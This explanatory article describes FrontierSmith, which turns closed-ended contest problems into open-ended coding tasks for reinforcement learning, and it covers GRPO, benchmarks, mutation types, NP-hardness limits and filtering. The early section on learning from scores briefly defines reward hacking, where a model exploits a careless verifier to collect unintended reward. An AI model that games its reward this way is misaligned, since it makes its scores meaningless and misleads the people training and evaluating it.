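# Generating open-ended reinforcement-learning tasks by mutating closed-ended ones

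## What is an open-ended training task, and why are there so few?

Mutating closed-ended tasks into open-ended ones produces practice problems for language models that write code. A developer takes a programming problem with a right answer (the seed problem) and changes its goal, permitted outputs or permitted inputs (a mutation) so that the new problem has many acceptable answers and no identifiable best one. In *FrontierSmith*, He, Mang and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that does this to programming-contest problems, then trained two models on 200 of the results. The aim is to increase the supply of open-ended problems. Coding models improve by practising on problems that a computer can mark, and nearly all of these have answers that are either right or wrong, while in much real engineering some solutions are better than others.

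### Learning from scores

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model uses its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights based on scores for the text the model writes.

In each training round, the model reads a problem statement, reasons in text and then writes a program. This complete attempt is called a rollout. A separate program, the verifier, runs the submission on a set of test inputs and returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-reward rollouts more likely and those of low-reward rollouts less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model. An environment consists of a problem statement, its test inputs, its verifier and a place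 to run code.

No one has to show the model a good solution. The verifier alone determines what counts as good, so if it is carelessly written, the model can learn to collect reward in ways the task's author never intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

A reward is hard to interpret on its own. On an easy problem 0.6 may be a poor result, and on a brutal one it may be the best the model has ever managed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which He and colleagues use, gets around this by having the model attempt the same problem several times and comparing the attempts with each other. If the rollouts in a group earn rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

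$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and only the first program passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If two of the four had passed, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and each success would get an advantage of only +1. The algorithm uses the advantage as a multiplier when it raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. It also limits how much a single update can change the model.

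When all four rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This often happens on pass-or-fail problems that are far too hard or far too easy, which is one reason to want graded scores.

### A right answer, or a better one

Sorting a list of numbers is a closed-ended task. For the input 3, 1, 2, the only correct output is 1, 2, 3. The verifier compares the program's output with the correct one, and once a program passes every test within the time limit, there is nothing left to improve. In general, answers to closed-ended tasks are either right or wrong, and a computer can check them quickly.

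*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made up entirely of open-ended computing tasks, includes a packing problem. A program must fit every piece in a collection of polyominoes, shapes built from unit squares like Tetris pieces, into the smallest possible grid. The verifier first checks that no pieces overlap or extend past the edge, then computes the density, the share of the grid that the pieces cover. A human expert's program reached 87%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 47%. Both packings are valid, so a pass-or-fail verifier that checked only validity would give them the same score.

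For large inputs, it is impractical to compute the best packing and mark every answer against it, because packing of this kind is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows extremely quickly with the size of the input. A computer can try every packing of five polyominoes but not of a few hundred, so programmers use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that find good answers without guaranteeing the best one. There are many heuristics to choose from.

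An open-ended task, then, is one with many valid answers of differing quality and no practical way to prove that one of them is the best. Writing a poem is also open-ended in the everyday sense, but no program can score poems reliably, and the training loop above needs a trustworthy automatic score. Scheduling jobs on a cluster of machines, an example from He and colleagues, does qualify. A program can easily check that every job has a machine and measure how long the whole batch takes or how much energy it uses, but proving that no better schedule exists is impractical at production scale.

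Mang and colleagues turn this into three conditions. First, the best answer must be unknown or out of reach across the problem's instances, so that progress has to come from ideas, search and tuning. Second, a deterministic program must be able to check whether any answer is valid and give it a number, so that luck and human taste don't affect the score. Third, the problem must come with a generator, a program that produces fresh instances of adjustable difficulty. For the polyominoes, the generator only needs to vary the number and shape of the pieces. Without a generator, a model could score well by memorizing good answers to a fixed list of inputs.

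Problems usually meet the first condition by being NP-hard, but there are other ways. Of the 107 algorithmic problems in the original FrontierCS, 51 are interactive, meaning the program has to uncover something hidden by asking the judge questions, and it scores better the fewer questions it needs. These problems are hard largely because the program is missing information.

### How experts write one

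FrontierCS is also the best-documented case of people making open-ended problems by hand. Its algorithmic problems come mostly from programming contests, where problems normally have a single best answer and a pass-or-fail judge. Experts rewrite these problems in three stages.

First, someone at the level of a finalist in the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main university competition, proposes a new version of a problem by linking to the original and describing the intended change. Other experts then check whether the new version allows several approaches, whether its scoring would separate good programs from mediocre ones, and whether the problem statement is clear.

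Implementation is the laborious part. The expert replaces the single-answer goal with one that solutions can meet to varying degrees, fixes the input and output formats, writes the verifier, prepares test data, and writes a reference solution that must beat the best language models by a wide margin. The scoring scale runs from a trivial baseline solution to that human reference, so a small improvement earns a small amount of credit. Ordinary contests also give partial credit, but contestants earn the points for a group of tests only if they pass all of them. A program that exceeds the time or memory limit scores nothing, so a submission can't raise its score just by using more computation.

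In the review stage, a second expert checks that no optimal or nearly optimal solution is known, that the score reflects progress, that the human reference still scores highest, and that the verifier and tests are sound. Frontier-CS, the project behind the benchmark, gives the example in its slides of World Map, a problem from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics that now has an open-ended version.

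In a second track, doctoral students turn their own unsolved research questions into tasks, in areas such as databases and operating systems. Each task needs its own purpose-built testing environment. Here too, the evaluation must be deterministic and may not rely on human opinion or use a language model as judge.

The problems in ALE-Bench, the other main benchmark, were open-ended from the start. They come from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Sakana AI, which built the benchmark with AtCoder, describes contests in which about 1,000 programmers, many of them working in industry, spend between four hours and two weeks on a single optimization problem. In one contest, AHC039, the program must draw a polygon on a map of fish, with a limit on its perimeter and two seconds of computing time. It earns a point for each mackerel inside and loses one for each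 sardine. The benchmark has 40 routing, scheduling and similar problems with no known optimum, and it ranks programs by score (*ALE-Bench*, 2025). According to the *ALE-Bench* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models submit repeatedly and get feedback, and a formula then converts their scores into a "Performance" figure, similar to a chess rating, based on where they would have placed among the human contestants.

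### How well models do now

The figures usually cited on this subject date from December 2025, when FrontierCS appeared. Human experts scored 95.41 on its algorithmic problems and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 29.37, a gap that He and colleagues attribute to the shortage of open-ended training data. The project's page, *Frontier CS*, has a newer leaderboard, dated 29 January 2026, for a larger set of 172 algorithmic problems. On these, the human reference scored 86.99, Gemini 3.0 Pro 33.12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking 32.40. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 46.55 on the 68 research problems.

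Even for January, part of the gap is built in, because a problem gets into the algorithmic track only if the human reference is well ahead of the best model. The result also depends heavily on how many tries the model gets. Wizwand's *Open-ended Computer Science Problem Solving on Frontier-CS*, a page that gathers published results, lists GPT-5 at 20.64, with a median of 0, when it answers once. Under AdaEvolve, a February 2026 search method that has the model repeatedly revise its programs based on their scores, GPT-5 averages 61.33, with a median of 75.15.

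On heuristic contests, where people and machines face the same problem, progress has been faster still. Sakana AI's agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025, as the company reported in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. An OpenAI model came second in that year's world final, and in December Sakana AI's agent won an ordinary contest against 804 people. For the July 2026 final, the organizers picked a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, but OpenAI's system won, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten the OpenAI model a year earlier, wrote that it "completely demolished" the human field, and he guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. That same week, OpenAI's system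 also solved all five problems in the closed-ended division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

Scores on the fish problem suggest the same thing. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) lists a score of 566,997 for the human who won the contest. With 16 rounds to refine a program, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 589,508 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 549,790. When Opus 5 kept improving one program over 15 working sessions, with a written instruction to prefer bold changes, its runs averaged 571,927. The contest dates from 2024, so its winning ideas may be in newer models' training data, which is a reason to give the live finals more weight.

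In *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026), Mang, Zheng and colleagues wrote that agents still stay below the top human experts on FrontierCS, ALE-Bench and the AtCoder heuristic contests, but the July final had already disproved this for the contests. Their new benchmark is harder. They made nearly all of its 48 tasks by deleting a research paper's main contribution from its published code and asking an agent to write something better. An agent passes only if its code beats the paper's code on every measure and every hidden workload. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 12 agents, passed 58% of the time, and 16 of the tasks were not passed by any agent.

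So the complaint that models are bad at open-ended coding no longer holds for the strongest systems when they have a lot of computing power. Sakana AI's winning agent made 4,773 calls to language models during a four-hour contest, at a cost of about $1,300. That result doesn't show what a model can do in one or a few attempts, and the relevant FrontierCS scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Training on open-ended tasks is meant to improve those few attempts, in the hope that models will then need less search.

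### Why the supply is small

HardTests, a 2025 collection of closed-ended contest problems with tests for checking solutions, has 47,136 problems. The version of *FrontierCS* presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 has 240 open-ended problems, and ALE-Bench has 40. That is roughly 168 closed-ended problems for every open-ended one. The imbalance is even greater for training, because the 280 open-ended problems are meant for evaluating models, and a developer who trains on them can no longer use them to test what the model has learned.

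Much of the difference is historical accident. Programming contests have run for decades, and each ordinary round produces several problems with tests and accepted solutions, which researchers can collect with little effort. Heuristic contests are newer and have one problem each. Sakana AI's agent won the 58th contest in AtCoder's heuristic series in December 2025, so the series had produced fewer than 60 problems by then.

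The rest of the difficulty is the labour each problem takes. He et al. list what a new problem needs: a well-designed objective, a verifier that returns degrees of quality, and reliable test inputs. Someone must also judge whether the problem is open-ended in practice, because one approach may turn out to beat all the others, which would make it a closed-ended problem with a complicated scoring rule. FrontierCS also requires that a human outperform the best available model, which becomes harder to satisfy with every new model generation.

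Generators do not solve this, because a program that produces a million polyomino instances overnight still produces only polyomino packing problems. He et al. make this objection to NP-Engine, an earlier training set with hand-written generators and verifiers for ten classical NP-hard problems. The difficulty varies, but the model always practises the same ten problems. New problems, with goals and rules that call for different ideas, are scarce, and until recently an expert had to write each one. The FrontierCS experts had shown that an existing contest problem is a good starting point, and FrontierSmith uses a language model to do the rewriting they did by hand.

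## How is a solved problem mutated into one with no known best answer?

He and colleagues describe every programming problem as a triple $(\mathcal{O}, \mathcal{C}_I, \mathcal{C}_O)$ of its goal, the inputs it permits, and the conditions a valid output must meet. The goal can be a specific answer, a yes-or-no decision, a property the output must have, or a quantity to maximize or minimize. In sorting, the goal is increasing order, the permitted inputs are lists of numbers up to some length, and an output is valid if it contains exactly the numbers in the input.

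A mutation changes one or more of these parts so that the seed's fast method no longer finds the best answer, but a program can still check and score submitted answers. In a blog post about the project, He and colleagues advise against asking a language model to invent open-ended problems from scratch. Programming contests have produced more than 100,000 public problems, and changing one part of a working problem takes much less work than inventing all three.

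### The three mutations

The simplest mutation changes the goal. An example from He and colleagues starts from 2-SAT, in which a program is given a list of conditions with two terms each, such as "a or b" and "b or not c", and must decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. This is easy because if one term of a condition is false, the other must be true. A program can follow these consequences from variable to variable, and the list is contradictory only if making some variable true forces it to be false and making it false forces it to be true.

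The mutated problem, Min-True 2-SAT, has the same inputs, but the program must find an assignment that meets every condition with as few true variables as possible. For example, each variable could be a possible camera at a junction in a building, and each condition a corridor that needs a camera on at least one end. If corridors run from junction a to junctions b, c and d, cameras at b, c and d cover all three corridors, and so does a single camera at a. Both answers are correct in 2-SAT, but the second is better in Min-True 2-SAT because the first uses three times as many cameras. With thousands of junctions, following the consequences of each choice is no longer enough, because it shows which choices are compatible but not which compatible set uses the fewest cameras.

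Restricting the allowed outputs keeps the goal the same but rules out the easy answers. The seed here is the minimum spanning tree problem. Its input is a graph, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them, and each edge has a number called its weight. The program must choose edges that connect all the vertices with the smallest possible total weight. Kruskal's 1956 algorithm always finds such a set by going through the edges in order of increasing weight and keeping each one unless it would close a loop.

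Suppose a hub H has an edge of cost 1 to each of three leaves, A, B and C, and the edges between leaves cost 2. Kruskal's algorithm picks the three hub edges, for a total of 3. If a new rule limits every vertex to two edges, the hub can keep only two of its edges, so the third leaf must connect to another leaf, and the total rises to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. No valid tree is cheaper, since any tree on four vertices has three edges and at most two of them can cost 1.

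Kruskal's method, with the new rule added, still finds that answer. It fails if C is further away. Suppose the edge from H to C has length 2 and the edges from C to A and B have length 10 each. The method takes the two short edges from H to A and B, which fills the hub. Joining A to B would close a loop, so it has to use an edge of length 10 to reach C, for a total of 12. The best tree runs from C to H to A to B and has a total length of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. To find it, a program has to pass up a short edge early on because taking it would force a much longer one later, and there is no simple rule for when to do that.

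With a limit of two edges per vertex, a tree cannot branch, so it is a single path through every vertex. Finding the cheapest one is the travelling salesman problem without the trip home. Four vertices allow 12 such paths, ten allow about 1.8 million, and twenty allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Better methods avoid listing every path, but the problem is still NP-hard. *NeuroPrim* (2022) traces the NP-hardness of the limit-2 case to the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a path through every vertex exists at all. The problem is hard even when every edge costs the same, because it still contains the travelling salesman path problem, as Chaudhuri, Rao and colleagues point out in *What Would Edmonds Do?* (2007).

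The last mutation generalizes the inputs. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and the goal is to find the largest one. The seed problem from He and colleagues permits only bipartite graphs, in which the vertices are split into two sides and every edge runs from one side to the other, like a graph of workers and the jobs they can do. A theorem by Dénes Kőnig provides a shortcut for these graphs. The size of the largest independent set equals the number of vertices minus the size of the largest set of edges that share no endpoints, which fast programs can find.

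The mutation permits any graph, so the shortcut can give the wrong answer. A pentagon has five vertices and at most two edges that share no endpoint, so the shortcut gives 5 − 2 = 3. But any three vertices of a pentagon include two neighbours, so the true answer is 2. On arbitrary graphs, the problem is NP-hard, which follows directly from Richard Karp's 1972 proof that the closely related camera problem above is NP-hard.

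### Earlier uses of the idea

FrontierSmith mutates a seed by prompting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking with the seed's statement and the type of change wanted. The model identifies the three parts of the seed, then writes the new version. It can apply several mutations to one seed.

Researchers have asked language models to rewrite tasks this way since at least 2023, when Can Xu and colleagues introduced Evol-Instruct in *WizardLM*. They wanted more demanding instructions for training a chatbot than people tend to write. They had ChatGPT rewrite each of 52,000 instructions using one of six operations chosen at random. Five made the instruction harder, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. The sixth, which they called mutation, created a new, rarer instruction in the same field, inspired by the original. The prompts for harder versions allowed only 10 to 20 extra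 words at a time, so difficulty rose gradually. A filter discarded failures, such as rewrites that added nothing new. After four rounds they had 250,000 instructions.

They then trained a small model on 70,000 of these, and human judges preferred its answers to those of Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 real user conversations. Its win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the researchers' own test questions but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test questions. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers for Evol-Instruct, which had no verifier, so the model learned to imitate the answers whether or not they were right.

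In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024), Xia, Deng and Zhang used GPT-4 to transform the 164 problems of HumanEval, a popular coding test whose solutions had circulated online for years. Five of their seven transformations changed what the program had to do. For example, a problem about counting vowels became one with a custom list of vowels, or one that counts only lowercase vowels. The other two only reworded the problem. The resulting test, EvoEval, has 828 problems, and 51 models scored an average of 39.4% lower on it than on HumanEval. GPT-4 also wrote a correct solution for every new problem, and the researchers checked each one by hand, so EvoEval is as closed-ended as HumanEval.

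*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) is closer to FrontierSmith, and some of the same people built both. Its team interviewed eight people who set contest problems, and all eight said they often start from an existing problem and add, remove or alter a condition. AutoCode has a language model do the same to a randomly chosen problem from Codeforces, a contest website. The new problems have right answers, so the model also writes an efficient solution and a slow one that tries every possibility. AutoCode runs both on many test inputs and keeps the problem only if their outputs agree wherever the slow one finishes. This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct efficient solution from 86% to 94%.

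FrontierSmith can't use this check, because an open-ended problem has no known best answer at full size for two solutions to agree on. Brute force could still find the best answer on tiny inputs, which would be a useful test of a verifier, but it wouldn't find the best answer on the large inputs that make the problem open-ended.

Zhou and colleagues found in AutoCode that models told to alter a problem mostly put familiar techniques into familiar settings and seldom come up with a problem that needs a new idea. The altered problems were about 334 points harder than their seeds on Codeforces' rating scale, where 2,000 marks the top of the easy-to-medium range. OpenAI's o3 judged the results poorly. Its ratings correlated with those of human experts at only 0.07 on quality and 0.11 on novelty, while the experts' quality ratings correlated with each other at 0.71. This matters for FrontierSmith,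 which also uses a language model to judge its mutated problems, although it asks the model to judge something narrower than quality.

Work on closed-ended mutation has continued because older benchmarks no longer separate the best models. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that frontier models average above 90% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Its system mutates the solution first, then derives the problem statement and tests from the new solution, which guarantees that a correct answer exists. FrontierSmith instead changes the problem statement, with the aim of producing a problem that has no known best answer.

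### A round of FrontierSmith

He and colleagues describe the process as a loop (Algorithm 1 in their paper). The seed pool starts as the 47,136 HardTests problems. In each round, the system draws 1,000 seeds and GPT-5.4 Thinking writes mutated versions of them. As a first filter, the same model discards versions that do not look open-ended.

For each survivor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes ten solutions, and GPT-5.4 Thinking compares them to estimate idea divergence, the probability that two independently written solutions use different core strategies. Sonnet 4.6 then writes test inputs and verifiers for the 100 problems with the highest idea divergence. The system runs each problem's ten solutions on its tests and keeps the 50 problems whose solutions differ most in score. These 50 go into both the training set and the pool of possible seeds. Four rounds use 4,000 seed draws and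 yield 200 problems, or one for every 20 draws.

He and colleagues report that only 10% of the candidates that enter the testing stage come out with working tests and a verifier. If 100 enter each round, that leaves 10 rather than 50, and they do not explain the difference.

Returning finished problems to the pool also has little effect. He and colleagues write that each round draws on a more diverse set of seeds than the last. But if the system draws seeds evenly, the 50 new problems from the first round make up only about 0.1% of the pool in the second, so about one of that round's 1,000 seeds would be a generated problem. In the fourth round, about three would be. Over the whole run, around six of the 4,000 seeds would be generated problems, too few to show whether mutating a problem again makes it better, worse or only stranger. To find out, a developer would need many more rounds or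 a rule that favours new seeds.

Outsiders can inspect only a small part of the output. He and colleagues have released ten synthetic problems with their checkers and test data, but are withholding the program that runs the loop and the parts that generate tests and checkers. The ten have names like "Scorched Bridges Campaign" and "Quadratic Witness Packing", and judging by the names alone, about half are about placing equipment or designing a network.

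### The Yae Village problem

The paper prints two generated problems in full, without their seeds. In "Yae Village Defense Network", a village has up to 400 houses and up to 3,000 candidate roads, each with a building cost and a travel time. Before the first day, the program chooses which roads to build within a budget. Over up to 60 days, beasts attack particular houses. Each attack lasts for a stated range of days and does a stated amount of damage unless the village's defender, Sakura, visits the house in that time. The program plans her daily patrol, which must start and end at the shrine (house 1), use only the roads it built, and stay within that day's time limit. The goal is to minimize total damage.

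A road is worth building only if some patrol will use it, and the best patrols depend on which roads exist. Even planning a single day's patrol is related to the travelling salesman problem, since Sakura has to pick the most valuable houses she can reach in the time she has. She can also leave an attack that lasts a week until a quiet day. One program might spend the budget on reaching the houses under the worst attacks, while another might build a cheap network and then improve the patrols by trial and error. It's hard to say in advance which will do better.

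The baseline solution builds nothing and stays at the shrine. The score compares its damage with the submission's:

$$\text{score} = 10^6 \cdot \min\left(10,\ \frac{\text{baseline damage} + 1}{\text{submission's damage} + 1}\right)$$

In the problem's small example, attacks on houses 2, 3 and 4 do 5, 8 and 6 damage, so staying at home results in 19 damage. The sample answer builds two roads and saves houses 2 and 3, but takes 6 damage at house 4. Its score is one million times 20/7, or 2,857,142.

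This is a real optimization problem, but the published limits allow inputs that make it easy. Suppose the budget and the daily time limits are at their maximum of one billion. No road costs more than a million to build, and 399 roads are enough to connect 400 houses, so any connecting tree costs at most 399 million. Walking every road of the tree in both directions takes at most 798 million units of time. The program can therefore connect every house that has a route to the shrine and have Sakura visit all of them every day. The only damage left is to houses that no patrol could reach, so this plan is optimal, and a beginner could program it.

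The cap of 10 creates another known best answer. If the baseline's damage is 9,999, a program that reduces it to 999 gets the same maximum score as one that reduces it to zero. In the other printed problem, a program has to build a list of strings with a short sequence of commands. The baseline's cost is 20 and the cap is 2, so any answer with a cost of 10 or less gets the maximum score. The sample answer, with a cost of 8, already does. That sample is tiny, and larger tests may leave far more room for improvement. Whether either problem is open-ended depends on the test inputs, which the mutation does not determine.

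### What NP-hardness does and doesn't guarantee

He and colleagues write that after any of the three mutations there is no efficient way to certify the best answer at scale. For their textbook examples, theorists have proved that no fast method solves every instance unless P = NP. The problems the pipeline generates have no such proofs. Even if they did, NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and the particular inputs a model trains on may be easier.

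Finding the cheapest spanning tree with a limit on edges per vertex is NP-hard in general, but some inputs are easy. Suppose the hub in the example has 100 leaves instead of three, every other cost stays the same, and each vertex may have at most two edges. The tree must then be a path, which costs 198 if the hub is between the ends and 199 if it is at one end. Anyone can find the best answer and prove it, and the worst valid answer costs about half a percent more.

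Even on harder inputs, a program can often show that its tree is close to the best. The weight of the tree Kruskal's method finds without the two-edge rule is a lower bound, because adding a rule can't make the lightest tree lighter. If a direct edge never weighs more than a detour and every vertex is allowed at least two edges, the algorithm in *A Network-Flow Technique for Finding Low-Weight Bounded-Degree Spanning Trees* always finds a valid tree that weighs at most twice that bound. *A New Dynamic Programming Approach for Spanning Trees with Chain Constraints* (2023) cites a fast method that gives a tighter bound. The method's tree exceeds each vertex's limit by at most one edge and weighs no more than the best tree that obeys the limits, so a valid tree of the same weight must be the best.

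The mutation can also make the problem too hard. If many pairs of vertices have no edge between them, even finding a tree that obeys the limits is NP-hard. The generator then has to start from a valid tree and build each input around it, or there may be no baseline solution.

An instance must also be so large or awkward that nobody can practically compute its exact optimum, or it isn't open-ended. *OPT-Engine* (2026) describes a test of optimization skills that generates travelling salesman instances of adjustable size and uses a conventional solver to compute the exact optimum of each one. Every instance therefore has a known best answer, even though the problem is NP-hard. An instance that a contestant's program can't solve exactly in seconds may still have a known best answer, because whoever grades the answers can spend hours of computing on it.

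Approximation methods also narrow the room for improvement. When every condition in Min-True 2-SAT has the form "a or b", with no "not", the problem is the same as vertex cover, the camera problem. A simple method is to pick any corridor without a camera, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every corridor has one. The corridors picked this way never share a junction, and any solution needs at least one camera on each, so the method uses at most twice the minimum number of cameras. In 1992, Dan Gusfield and Leonard Pitt found a method with the same guarantee for Min-True 2-SAT in general.

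If FrontierSmith used the camera method as a baseline and scored each submission by its relative saving, even a perfect program could earn at most 0.5. A weaker baseline, such as placing a camera at every junction, would allow higher scores, but then a model could collect much of the reward by rediscovering the simple method.

No fast method can guarantee anything better than that factor of 2. As Bazzi, Fiorini and colleagues (2015) explain in *No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover within a Factor 2-ε*, this follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in complexity theory. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its models, with a computer-checked certificate, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*. This limit helps training by ruling out a single trick that always lands close to the optimum and so ends the problem.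 The drawback is that on some inputs no fast program will do much better than the simple method. The inputs worth practising on are those where the simple method does badly and a better idea helps, and knowing that the problem is NP-hard doesn't help find them.

Independent set is almost the same problem as vertex cover, but their guarantees differ completely, as Luca Trevisan's survey, *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, explains. The junctions without cameras in a valid camera plan always form an independent set, so the smallest cover leaves the largest independent set. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and its smallest cover has 520, which leaves an independent set of 480. The camera method guarantees only a cover of at most 1,040 vertices, more than the graph contains, so the cover could include every vertex and leave an empty independent set.

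Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a much better worst-case approximation than returning a single vertex. *Approximating Independent Sets Using Additive Combinatorics* (2026) describes results by Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman showing that, for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a factor of $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the largest independent set on a graph with $N$ vertices. Returning a single vertex already achieves a factor of $N$.

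Asking for the largest independent set can therefore leave a much wider gap between a poor answer and the best one than asking for the smallest cover, even on the same graphs. These results concern specially constructed graphs, however. The mutated problem allows any graph, including bipartite ones, so a poorly designed generator that produces mostly bipartite graphs would bring back the solved problem.

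A problem can also lose its open status later. Many mutated problems will have neither a known fast method nor a proof of NP-hardness, and for those "no known best answer" describes only what was known when the problem was mutated. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an OpenAI model, includes a polynomial-time (efficient) method for a form of scheduling on three identical machines.

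In their blog post, He and colleagues concede that they can't ask a language model to prove a problem NP-hard, or to tell whether a given amount of computing is enough to find the best answer. Instead, they can have a model attempt each problem several times and check whether the attempts rely on different ideas.

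## How can one tell that a mutated problem is really open-ended?

He et al. have no proofs that the mutated problems are open-ended, so they rely on the loop's two filters. One has a language model read the problem statement, and the other checks how much ten sample solutions vary.

### Judging the problem statement

GPT-5.4 Thinking, which also writes the mutations, checks three conditions. The problem must ask for the best value of something, with no known optimum. Several distinct strategies must be plausible. A scoring program must be able to rank submissions meaningfully. The system discards any problem that fails one of these conditions.

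He and colleagues tested this judge on problems whose status they already knew. It wrongly kept 9 of 100 closed-ended problems from HardTests and wrongly rejected 19 of 100 open-ended problems from FrontierCS. They accept the wrong rejections because they would rather lose some good problems than lower the standard. With so many seeds, rejected problems are also easy to replace.

The share of kept problems that are open-ended depends on how well the mutations worked as well as on these error rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 mutated problems are open-ended. The judge keeps 405 of them and 45 of the closed-ended ones, so 90% of the problems it keeps are open-ended. If only 100 of the 1,000 are open-ended, it keeps 81 of them and 81 closed-ended ones, and the share falls to 50%.

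The 9% is probably too low for mutated problems. An ordinary contest problem requires an exact answer, which is obvious from the statement, but a failed mutation still has a quantity to minimize or maximize and a scoring rule. "Yae Village" would probably meet all three conditions as written, and it becomes closed-ended only if the test inputs have generous budgets and time limits. The judge can't check the inputs because they don't exist yet.

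### Idea divergence

The second filter measures how much solutions to a problem vary. For a candidate problem $c$, He and colleagues define idea divergence as

$$d(c) = \Pr\left[\text{strategy}(s_i) \neq \text{strategy}(s_j)\right]$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are solutions that a model writes independently, and $\text{strategy}(s)$ is the core idea of a solution. Two programs that follow the same rule with different data structures share a strategy. A low value suggests that one strategy wins outright, which would make the problem closed-ended in practice.

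The simplest way to estimate $d(c)$ is to compare solutions in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes $n = 10$ solutions, and GPT-5.4 Thinking labels each pair 1 if the strategies differ and 0 if they match. The estimate is the average label:

$$\hat d(c) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \text{Judge}(s_i, s_j)$$

Ten solutions make 45 pairs. Suppose eight of them share one idea, and the other two use ideas that differ from it and from each other. The eight make 28 matching pairs and the other 17 pairs differ, so the estimate is 17/45, or 0.38. If the ten were instead split evenly between two ideas, 25 pairs would differ and the estimate would be 0.56. To reduce the number of queries, the judge labels all the pairs within a small group at once, and the system averages over the groups.

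After the system has built tests and a verifier for the 100 top-ranked problems, it can also compare what the programs do. On each test $k$ of $m$ tests, solution $i$ gets a score $q_{ik}$ between 0 and 1, and the list of its scores is its score vector. The distance between the score vectors of solutions $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} (q_{ik} - q_{jk})^2}$$

and the execution estimate is the average of this distance over all 45 pairs.

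For example, one program scores 0.6 on two tests with sparse graphs and 0.2 on two with dense graphs, and another does the reverse. Both average 0.4, but the distance between them is 0.4 because their scores differ by that much on every test. This estimate can pick up differences that the judge would ignore, such as those between two versions of one idea that balance speed and accuracy differently. But two programs with the same score on every test have a distance of zero, however different their methods.

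### What the measurements show

He and colleagues checked both estimates on 10 tasks from each of four sources, again using 10 Sonnet 4.6 solutions per task. The HardTests problems came from its hardest tier.

| Source | Type of task | Judge's estimate | Execution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSmith | generated, open-ended | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| FrontierCS | human-curated, open-ended | 0.40 | 0.11 |
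| ALE-Bench | human-curated, open-ended | about 0.4 | 0.24 |
| HardTests | closed-ended | 0.14 | 0.08 |

FrontierSmith's own row is weak evidence, because the system chose those problems for the differences among Sonnet's solutions, and the test then measured the same thing with the same model. The FrontierCS problems weren't chosen that way, so comparing them with HardTests is a fairer test. The judge's estimate separates the two sets well, at 0.40 against 0.14. The execution estimate separates them by only 0.03, which could easily be chance with ten tasks each.

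Even a score of 0.4 is compatible with one dominant idea. The example above, in which eight of ten solutions do the same thing, scores 0.38, and two equally popular ideas would score well above 0.4. HardTests would score its 0.14 if seven of the ten problems had a single odd solution and the other three had none. So the measured gap could be as small as two solutions in ten departing from the usual approach, compared with fewer than one in ten. The averages could also hide a mixture, since four problems with ten different ideas each and six problems with one idea each would average 0.4.

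He and colleagues also ran three coding agents on the same 40 tasks, on the theory that open-ended problems benefit from longer effort. An agent running on Sonnet 4.6 averaged 113 turns and 6.3 million tokens on the FrontierSmith tasks, similar to its effort on ALE-Bench. But the agents finished the FrontierCS tasks about as quickly as the closed-ended ones, even though experts wrote and reviewed FrontierCS to be open-ended. A short session is therefore weak evidence about whether a problem is open-ended.

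### Does filtering help training?

To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller of their two models, on 200 mutated problems that had not gone through either filter. It scored 8.57 on FrontierCS and 564.4 on ALE-Bench. The same model trained on filtered problems scored 10.62 and 633.6.

Before training, the model scored 1.80 and 327.2, so the unfiltered mutated problems produced about 77% of the full gain on both benchmarks, and filtering added the rest. The gain from filtering is less certain, because each score is the best among versions of the model saved every ten training steps, and the comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind. The experiment also removed both filters together, so that gain might come entirely from the three simple conditions rather than from idea divergence.

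### Other reasons for solutions to differ

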